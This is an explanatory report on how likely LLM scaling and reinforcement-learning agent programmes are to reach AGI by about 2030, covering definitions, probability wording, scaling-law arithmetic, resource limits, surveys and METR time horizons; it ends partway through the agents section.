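# How likely current research programmes are to produce general intelligence in the near term

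## What is being estimated, and what "high" and "medium-high" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel introduced the term around 2007 to distinguish this kind of AI from narrow AI, such as a program that can only play chess (Todd, *Do we already have AGI?*). People disagree about whether any existing system qualifies as AGI, and several of the largest technology companies are trying to build one that clearly does.

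Researchers are pursuing general intelligence in different ways. The best-funded approach trains very large neural networks to predict text, then trains them further by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check. Some laboratories expect AI systems to take over AI research and find the remaining steps themselves. Smaller groups build learned models of how the physical world behaves, software that solves problems by searching for short programs, or simulations of brains. Each of these is a research programme, meaning a line of work with a common method and a common view of what general intelligence requires. Informed people rate the same programme's chance of success in the near term (to about 2030) as "high", "medium-high" or close to nil. They disagree partly about the technology and partly because they are estimating different things under the same name.

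Observers disagree about whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, launched on 3 September 2026, is AGI. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told a news conference that people may one day date the creation of AGI to "about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Analysts at the research firm Forrester called Astra an early form of "competent" AGI, but acknowledged that what it learns lasts only for a session. The AGI Society concluded that the published evidence does not yet establish AGI. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* attributes the disagreement to differences in test set-ups and criteria.

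### The targets

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this into two conditions, breadth and autonomy. Fletcher and Khan (2026) note in *Pathways to AGI* that "most" could mean most tasks, most hours or most wages, and that "humans" could mean the best person at a task, an average one or one picked at random. They also describe a more precise economic test proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes his "Economic Turing Test" for a job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI, and the threshold is passing for half of all jobs, weighted by money. Leaked documents from OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft contained a cruder criterion, $100 billion in profits, which a company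 could reach with an excellent product that lacks general intelligence.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the target in the large surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, is much harder to meet. It arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom used the same label for machines that can carry out most human professions about as well as a typical person. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), uses both definitions, so readers could easily match the researchers' dates to the wrong one. The wording matters a great deal. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues gave a median of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for "full automation of labor", although the questionnaire told respondents in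 both cases to consider feasibility, not adoption.

For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026). This includes barristers, actuaries and film editors but not plumbers. AI that falls short in even one of the included occupations does not count as AGI.

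Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events and are scored for accuracy, uses specific tests so that its questions can be settled. Its easier question, on "weakly general" AI, requires one system that passes a Turing test (convincing judges in conversation that it is human), resolves ambiguous pronouns, does well on the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam and learns an old Atari game from limited play. The harder question has an adversarial Turing test, in which the examiner tries to expose the machine. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* lists its other requirements, which include expertise across many domains and enough robotic skill to assemble a car from instructions (a scale model, in the question's own text). Sarma and colleagues suspect that such concrete criteria make the platforms' forecast dates earlier, because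 a list of tests is narrower than what most people mean by general intelligence. The robotics requirement has the opposite effect, because a system could satisfy every purely cognitive definition and still lack the physical skill to pass.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, separates "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, from "full AGI", which covers the whole human range, up to new scientific theories and symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so the date in any forecast of his that says only "AGI" is ambiguous by about that much. Legg had earlier defined AGI as better than typical human performance on virtually all such tasks. Marcus objected in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* that even this earlier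 definition moved the goalposts from what he and Legg had discussed in public a year before.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most quantitative definition. It counts a system as AGI if it equals or surpasses "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the psychological model behind most modern intelligence tests, which is based on a century of statistical research into how people's scores on different tests correlate. Each of ten domains is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 points for reasoning on unfamiliar problems and 4 for working memory. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability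 to learn something new and retain it. The score deliberately excludes physical skill and economic value. The paper and the project's web page list results for only these two models.

The 57% figure depends on how the domain scores are combined, so it does not necessarily mean "more than halfway". In a plain average, a high score in mathematics can offset a complete lack of lasting memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the plain average with the generalised mean, [(s₁ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ)/10]^(1/p), where each s is a domain score. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and lower values of p give more weight to the weakest domains. Averaging the results from p = −1 to p = 1, Fourati gets 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. His strict figures depend in part on a technical choice. A single true zero would make the geometric mean (p = 0) exactly zero, so he substitutes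 a tiny positive number. The choice of average still matters for forecasting, because it changes how much an improvement in a weak domain raises the overall score. When Fourati raised memory storage from 0 to 30% and changed nothing else, the strict score rose substantially, whereas the same change adds 3 points to the plain average.

Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gives a 50% chance that a system will score at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030 (Khoja and Hiscott 2025, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*). A system could reach 95 with half marks for memory and full marks elsewhere. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) interprets the psychometric standard as requiring parity across the whole profile, which such a system would not meet. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), a Google DeepMind group that includes Legg, have proposed a different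 taxonomy of cognition, with ten faculties.

The table puts the targets in rough order, easier ones first. The order of the middle rows is arguable.

| Target | Standard of comparison | What the system must do | Physical work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | Fixed test results | Four tests | No |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Most people | The cognitive tasks they typically do | No |
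| Hendrycks and colleagues, 100% | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive domains | No |
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans", unspecified | Most economically valuable work | Unclear |
| Metaculus, "general" AI | Fixed tests and a hostile examiner | Conversation, expertise, robotics | Yes |
| LEAP panel | 90th-percentile professional | Every mainly non-physical occupation | No |
| HLMI | Human workers, on quality and cost | Every task | Yes |

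All of these concern what a system can do. Sarma and colleagues separate that from when firms start using the system and when it affects wages or productivity, both of which come later. American factories, for example, took two to four decades to get sector-wide productivity gains from electricity. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right. But Sarma and colleagues also find that people still disagree substantially when they share a definition and look at the same data.

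### Three probabilities that look alike

Even if everyone agrees on the target, "How likely is this programme?" can mean three things: the chance that the programme succeeds by some date, the chance that it succeeds before any other, or the chance that the first success uses it, given that somebody succeeds.

Suppose three invented programmes, A, B and C, have chances of 50%, 20% and 10% of reaching the target by 2030. If they are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. Without independence, that chance can be anywhere from 50%, if B and C succeed only when A does, to 80%, if no two ever succeed together. Real programmes share chips, investors and often components, and a shortage of computing power would hurt most of them at once. In this example, such links would lower the figure from 64% towards 50%. Competition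 for the same money and researchers would raise it, though probably by less.

To find out who comes first, one needs an assumption about timing. Let the programmes be independent, and let those that succeed be equally likely to get there first:

| Programme | Succeeds by 2030 | Succeeds first, by 2030 | Share of first successes, given one by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 43% | 67% |
| B | 20% | 14% | 22% |
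| C | 10% | 7% | 11% |
| Total | – | 64% | 100% |

Programme A's likelihood can correctly be given as 50%, 43% or 67%, depending on what is being estimated. If each programme's chance of success by 2030 were ten times lower, at 5%, 2% and 1%, the chance of any success would fall from 64% to about 8%, but Programme A's share of first successes would fall only from 67% to 63%. Calling A "the most likely route to AGI" therefore only ranks it against the other programmes, and the claim would hold equally well if AGI were a century away.

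Forecasters on Metaculus have answered a conditional question of this kind, Barnett's *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* Deep learning is the use of many-layered neural networks. In November 2024 the page showed a median of 95% from 267 forecasters (the mean was 85%, because some had gone much lower). The question assumes that AGI arrives, so someone who expects it in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2100 can both answer 95%. The chance that deep learning produces AGI by 2030 is 95% multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives by then at all. If that second chance is 10%, the result is 9.5%, and if it is 60%, the result is 57%. This calculation assumes that deep learning's share is the same for early arrivals as for late ones. The figure is also of little use for choosing among programmes, because large language models, most reinforcement learning and most world models all rest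 on deep learning. When programmes overlap, the first success may count for several of them, so their shares can add up to more than 100%.

### Words for probabilities

"High" and "medium-high" are ordinal ratings. They only rank the programmes that one assessor has rated, and nobody has fixed the numbers they stand for or the distance between them. One assessor may call 40% "high" because most ambitious research programmes fail, while another may call 65% "medium-high" because it falls well short of certainty, so the stronger word can describe the lower chance. The 64% calculation also requires numerical probabilities, which these ratings don't provide.

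US intelligence analysts faced this problem in 1951, when an estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write the estimate and later ran the office that produced such estimates, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled and had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

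Kent proposed a fixed list of phrases with numbers attached. The US intelligence community now has an official one in Intelligence Community Directive 203, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has its own. The three do not agree with one another:

| Chance | Kent (1964) | Directive 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Almost certainly not (2–12%) | Very unlikely (5–20%) | Very unlikely (0–10%) |
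| 30% | Probably not (20–40%) | Unlikely (20–45%) | Unlikely (0–33%) |
| 60% | Chances about even (40–60%) | Likely (55–80%) | About as likely as not (33–66%) |
| 85% | Probable (63–87%) | Very likely (80–95%) | Likely (66–100%) |
| 97% | Almost certain (87–99%) | Almost certain (95–99%) | Very likely (90–100%) |

An analyst in Washington and a climate scientist who both give an event a 60% chance would have to describe it in different words. Publishing a scale does not fully prevent misunderstanding. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from IPCC reports and found that readers took the probability terms to be less extreme than the IPCC intended, even with the official key available. Printing the numbers in the sentence itself helped more.

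Neither official scale has "high" or "medium-high" as a grade of likelihood. The IPCC uses "high" and "medium" to grade confidence, which depends on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. High confidence doesn't imply high likelihood, since one can have high confidence that an event is very unlikely. An unexplained "high" for a research programme could refer to likelihood, confidence, or a mixture of the two.

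### Calibration and the Brier score

Another advantage of numbers is that events can show them to be wrong. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is zero, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

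If a forecaster gives 70% to each of ten events and seven happen, each of those seven adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and each of the other three adds 0.7² = 0.49, so the score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49)/10 = 0.21. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, yet this score is only a little better than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. A forecaster who could distinguish the events, giving 90% to the seven and 20% to the three, would score 0.019. One who gave 95% to all ten would score 0.27, which is worse than saying 50% every time.

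Calibration can be measured only over many resolved questions, and AGI by 2030 is a single question. A forecast of 80% will receive a Brier score of 0.04 if AGI arrives by then and 0.64 if it does not (lower is better), and a good forecaster could receive either. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, so evidence of forecasters' calibration has to come from other questions, mostly shorter-term and easier ones.

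## Scaling up pretrained language models

In pretraining, the first stage of building a large language model, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The scaling claim is that repeating this stage with a bigger network, more text and more computing power will produce a more capable model each time, and eventually general intelligence, without any new principle. DeepMind researchers came close to this view in 2022. *Position* (2026), a paper that favours systems of AI agents instead, quotes them as expecting that an agent competent at many tasks "can be obtained by scaling data, compute and parameters".

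Many more people support the weaker claim that larger-scale pretraining is necessary, with other kinds of training added on top. All the leading laboratories now work this way. Someone can consistently believe that larger-scale pretraining is very important and that scaling alone is unlikely to produce general intelligence.

### The scaling law

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

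L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of prediction error that rises as the model assigns lower probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, since nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose. The second term is the extra error from having a finite network, and the third is the extra error from having finite text. The exponents α and β determine how quickly those two terms shrink as N and D grow.

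Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a larger network means less text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best balance between the two. When the scaling exponents α and β are about equal, the best number of tokens per parameter hardly changes with the budget. Hoffmann's group settled on about 20 and trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. GPT-3 and other earlier models had only one or two tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), so they were too large for their training budgets. A ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model on far more text because it is cheaper to run.

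The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in one of the original plots and refitted the formula. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the 20 that Hoffmann's group had used. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that the fitting software had stopped too early. Rounding had increased the error. The corrected constants are E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366, which give a ratio of about 20.

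With these constants, Chinchilla's loss comes to 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.974. Ten times the compute is enough to train a network 3.2 times as large on 3.2 times as much text (3.2 is the square root of ten). The two reducible terms then fall to 0.055 and 0.049, for a loss of 1.921. The last column of the table converts the loss into a more intuitive quantity, the number of equally likely options for the next token that would give the same loss.

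| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Equally likely choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 7.2 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 6.8 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.863 | 6.4 |
| Unlimited | – | – | 1.817 | 6.2 |

Each tenfold increase cuts the error that scaling can remove by about a third, so the absolute gains shrink from 0.053 to 0.035 to 0.023. The formula has always predicted smaller gains, so they are no sign that scaling has stopped working, though *Position* treats them as a bottleneck.

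The figures for very large models deserve some caution. Hoffmann's experiments covered models of up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, so even the first row lies outside the range of the data. The original constants would have given a gain of 0.067, not 0.053, for the first tenfold increase. The constants also depend on the training data and network design, so cleaner text or a better design can lower the loss at the same level of compute.

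### From prediction error to general ability

The formula predicts only loss, so the claim that scaling will produce general intelligence needs a further argument that lower loss would lead to it.

That argument starts from how hard it is to predict the next number in a worked tax calculation without doing the calculation, or the next line of a proof without following the proof. Text records the results of people's thinking on almost every subject, so a network that keeps getting better at predicting it may have to acquire more and more of the abilities that produced it.

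A drop in loss is hard to interpret because loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict. Suppose that one token in a thousand requires real reasoning, and that a model's probability for the right token in those cases rises from 1% to 50%. This large gain in ability would lower the average loss by only 0.004. The 0.053 reduction from ten times more compute could reflect a dozen such gains, or it could come entirely from better recall of names and stock phrases.

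*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) calls loss an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks and notes that Hoffmann's group also checked its conclusions on such tasks. Those checks show that lower loss usually comes with higher test scores, but they can't show that every human ability improves. For example, GPT-5 scored far higher than GPT-4 on the ten-domain test of Hendrycks and colleagues but made no progress on long-term memory storage. Pretraining ends before anyone uses the model, and a lower loss does not by itself give the network a way to keep learning afterwards.

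According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the scaling claim, objects that scaling laws are "empirical observations, like Moore's Law" and not properties of the universe. He is right about this, but an empirical regularity can still be useful for forecasting. Sarma and colleagues count scaling laws, along with trends in compute and investment, among the few inputs to AGI forecasts that have a real predictive signal. That signal is strongest for a model's loss and weakens with each step towards general ability.

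### How long the inputs can keep growing

*From AGI to ASI* (2026), which is about progress beyond general intelligence, suggests that the main question for scaling may be whether it can continue long enough, since money, technology and natural resources would all have to grow by many orders of magnitude. Developers who have not yet reached general intelligence face the same constraint.

High-quality text is the scarcest input. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI (AI100) asks an expert panel to assess the field every five years. According to Constantin (2026, *Stanford AI100 report*), the November 2026 panel concluded that scaling is running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for the most advanced models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason.

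The scaling law gives a rough idea of how a data shortage would affect the loss. Suppose that Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens were all the text in the world. A developer with ten times the compute would have to use all of it on a larger network, and the loss would fall to 1.929 instead of the 1.921 possible with more text, which is about 85% of the full gain. But the third term would stay at 0.075, so no amount of compute could bring the loss below 1.892. With enough text, a hundredfold increase in compute would bring it below that level. The real stock of text is much larger than 1.4 trillion tokens, but a shortage would follow the same pattern, with mild effects at first and then a floor on the loss.

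Developers can also train on the same text several times. Researchers have extended the formula to cover this by replacing D with a smaller, effective amount of text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that this extension wrongly assumes more training never worsens the loss on text the model has not seen.

Many skills have left hardly any text for a model to learn from. Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, gives the examples of private psychotherapy sessions, closed-door business negotiations, and factory workers' knowledge of obscure equipment. A larger network doesn't help with these unless it can infer the skills from other material.

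Electricity is a less immediate limit. Stanford (2026) cites estimates that GPT-4's training took about 25,000 chips, 100 days and 50 million kilowatt-hours, an average of about 21 megawatts. In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI put the largest operational AI data centre, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*). That is 45 times GPT-4's average, and newer chips also do more calculation per unit of electricity. Another tenfold increase at a single site would need the output of nine or ten large nuclear reactors. Developers could spread a training run over several sites, but they would still need the power, and local opposition is growing. Constantin reports that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

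Spending cannot keep growing at its present rate until 2030. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, up 77% on the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Another four years of 77% growth would take the total to about $7 trillion in 2030, nearly a quarter of what the US economy now produces in a year. Spending would still have risen only tenfold. If cheaper chips also tripled the compute each dollar buys, total compute would rise about thirtyfold, or one and a half steps down the table above. Not all of this money goes into training, since the same data centres also run finished models and serve other customers.

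Investors will keep funding scaling only if they expect returns. The AI100 panel found that AI's economic effects do not yet show up in macroeconomic data or company returns, and wrote that AI "is not yet paying its way". But revenue is growing quickly. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). That is about 9% of what the four companies planned to spend.

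These limits allow perhaps one or two more tenfold increases in training compute by 2030, and text is already the tightest constraint. So scaling could continue for several years, but someone who expects it to produce general intelligence has to believe that one or two more tenfold increases are enough.

### Measured progress since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, so that researchers can compare models evaluated on different benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so a model that scores 150 is not 20% more capable than one that scores 125. No score on the index corresponds to general intelligence.

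Epoch AI scores GPT-4 (March 2023) at 125.8, OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) at 142.3 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Its page *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model (September 2026) at 167. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies roughly 8 points a year in the earlier period. From GPT-5 to Astra, the score rose about 16 points a year, close to the newer trend.

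The faster rise supports the case for scaling alone only if pretraining caused it. The index cannot show whether it did, because it scores models after both pretraining and later training. A few months after the estimated turning point, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which it trains with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Reasoning models have held the top scores since. This timing suggests that later training caused much of the rise, but developers were also improving their data and spending more on compute at the same time.

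It may not be possible to divide the credit cleanly between pretraining and later training. According to R&D World, Greg Brockman told an interviewer that better pretraining "makes all the other steps much easier", because a more capable starting model makes fewer mistakes as it learns from its own attempts. If better pretraining alone added 5 points to a model's score, better later training alone added 5, and the two together added 15, the remaining 5 points would come from the combination, and crediting them to either stage would be arbitrary. Even to measure the separate effects, researchers would need scores for the same models before and after later training.

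### The AAAI survey

People who doubt the scaling claim often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The society brought together 24 experienced researchers to write a report on the future of the field, surveyed its wider community on the same topics, and published the results in March 2025 (AAAI, 2025).

The survey asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI would succeed, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". It had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. Academia was the main affiliation for 67% and a corporate research environment for 19%. North America accounted for 53%, Asia for 20% and Europe for 19%. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place, and 82% thought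 that AGI developed by private companies should be under public control. Van der Weij notes that 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

The 76% is the share of people who doubted scaling, so it does not mean that AAAI's members give scaling a 24% chance. The survey did not ask for probabilities, and the group's average would depend on them. If the doubters gave scaling a 15% chance on average and everyone else gave it 60%, the group's average would be about 26%. If the doubters gave it 2% instead, the average would be about 16%.

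The 76% may not be a share of all 475 respondents, because they chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the result is based on roughly 150 to 260 people. That is enough to show that a clear majority of those who answered were doubtful. But people with strong views on AGI may have been more likely to choose the topic, and a larger sample would not correct for that.

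The numbers are clearer than the question, which gives no date and doesn't define "current approaches". "Unlikely" could mean unlikely by 2030 or unlikely ever. One respondent may have had only pretraining in mind, while another included reasoning models, which were already on sale by the end of 2024. A respondent could also think that scaling will fail and still expect AGI soon, because somebody will find the missing idea. The survey is therefore weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

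AAAI's community also has a long tradition of research on logic and other explicit, rule-based methods. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of a system would have to consist of such symbolic techniques for it to reason at a human level. People who believe that would naturally doubt that more scaling is enough. They may be right, but the survey reflects the views of a research community with its own commitments, and few of its members work at the companies that train the largest models.

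All of the answers predate GPT-5 and every system released in 2026, and no later survey appears to have repeated the question. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), which predates ChatGPT, found that 57% of the language researchers it surveyed agreed that recent research had brought the field significantly closer to AGI. That is compatible with the AAAI result, since a researcher can think that a method has helped but that more of it will not be enough to reach AGI. The newest survey, described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), found that more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That is an opinion about policy, but it suggests that many researchers now take rapid progress seriously.

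The AI100 panel's doubts about scaling are more recent, but they are not fully independent of AAAI's. Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the AI100 panel, was also one of AAAI's 24 researchers. Peter Norvig, another AI100 member, contributed to AAAI's chapter on AGI. In 2023 Norvig co-wrote an essay arguing that existing language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, so the AI100 panel was not made up only of sceptics.

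### What rating the evidence supports

Supporters of scaling can point out that newer language models have done many of the things that critics had for years said larger models would never do. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. On this view, the burden of proof lies with those who predict a limit, because loss has fallen smoothly while capability has risen.

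This record reflects scaling combined with other improvements, however, and some of the people best placed to judge no longer expect scale to be enough. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has bet that researchers will find a new architecture that improves on today's as much as today's improved on its predecessors. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, takes this as an admission that scaling has failed. That goes further than Altman's words, since a person can expect a better method without thinking the present one inadequate. Still, Altman's bet would be surprising if he thought scaling alone was nearly sufficient.

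Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the most detailed case against near-term AGI and puts the chance of reaching it by any route before the end of 2032 at well under 0.1%. Bouchard's main argument is that general intelligence means learning quickly from little data, whereas today's systems learn slowly from a great deal. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, needed 60,000 years of simulated play to reach the top league. Even on generous assumptions, a human professional needs about 23 years, so the program learned more than 2,500 times more slowly. More data can make up for slow learning only where the data exist and the task stays the same.

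One of Bouchard's supporting claims, that no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field, no longer holds. Bouchard made it in November 2025, and in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). The manuscripts greatly weaken the case for a figure as low as 0.1%. They give less support to scaling alone, because OpenAI does not rely only on pretraining and models can practise mathematics against checkable answers. The argument about slow learning still stands.

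For scaling alone to succeed by 2030, developers must be able to keep increasing the inputs, the loss must keep falling as predicted, and the lower loss must bring every ability that is still missing. An optimist might give these conditions probabilities of 80%, 95% and 60%, each assuming the earlier conditions are met, for an overall chance of 46%. A sceptic might give 50%, 90% and 2%, for an overall chance of about 1%. These figures are illustrative, but nearly all of the difference comes from the third condition, for which the scaling law provides no evidence. If the sceptic accepted the optimist's first two figures, the overall chance would still be under 2%.

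The optimist's case therefore supports a rating of "medium" at best for scaling alone, and the sceptic's supports "very low". "Low", meaning a chance of perhaps 5% by 2030, fits the evidence better, because the third condition requires pretraining to supply lasting memory and quick learning, and larger models have so far shown little sign of acquiring either from pretraining. A rating of "high" or "medium-high" is defensible only for the weaker claim that large-scale pretraining will be one part of a generally intelligent system that gets its other abilities from elsewhere.

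## Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and long-running agents

Most people who expect general intelligence by about 2030 think reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining, will supply the abilities that pretraining has not. A developer gives the model problems whose answers a computer can check, then adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. This training produced reasoning models and now also produces agents, which use software tools to work on one task for hours.

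The argument for this programme has two premises. The first is that models are quickly mastering longer and harder checkable tasks, and will keep doing so. The second is that the ability they gain will carry over to work that computers can't check, such as choosing a research question or managing a project whose goals keep changing. If both are true, a system that can do a month of checkable work will soon be able to do a month of most other cognitive work, which would satisfy several definitions of AGI. The evidence for the first premise is strong, so the dispute is mostly about the second.

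### How the training works

The developer usually begins by training a pretrained model on worked solutions, so that it learns to write out its reasoning. The model then attempts a problem many times, and the attempts differ because it chooses each token partly at random. A program scores each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts succeed. The average mark is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below it. The training algorithm makes every token in the successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and every token in the failed ones less likely, with a weight of 0.25. Over many thousands of problems, habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working, become more common without anyone having to specify them. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek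 trained a model this way without any worked solutions, and the model's score on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length.

If all 16 attempts fail, every mark equals the average and the model learns nothing. Reinforcement learning can therefore only improve a model that already succeeds occasionally, which is one reason better pretraining helps.

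The developer turns the model into an agent by letting it write commands as well as answers. Software called a scaffold carries out each command, such as running a program or opening a file, and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another command, and the loop continues until the model marks the task as finished or reaches its usage limit. An automatic test checks the final result, and the reward applies to the whole sequence of actions. Unless the developer also rewards partial progress, an eight-hour task produces only one reward, as a two-minute task does, so the model learns much less from long tasks for the same amount of computing.

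### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of progress on such tasks is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to complete tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate.

METR measures how long the tasks take people by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, and relies on estimates for some tasks without reliable timings. The contractors have never seen the project, so a "two-hour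 task" is one that a new hire could finish in two hours, and someone who knew the project well might need far less time.

METR then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^k]

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon and k is the steepness of the curve. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p equals 0.8. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR evaluated in March 2026, the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours. Those two figures imply a k of about 1, and on that curve the model would reach 95% reliability only on tasks of about 50 minutes and 99% only on tasks of about 10 minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would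 take many more very short tasks.

A 50% success rate can be an average across tasks that a model always completes, tasks that it always fails and tasks with mixed results. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the first five values in this table, and METR the last:

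| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

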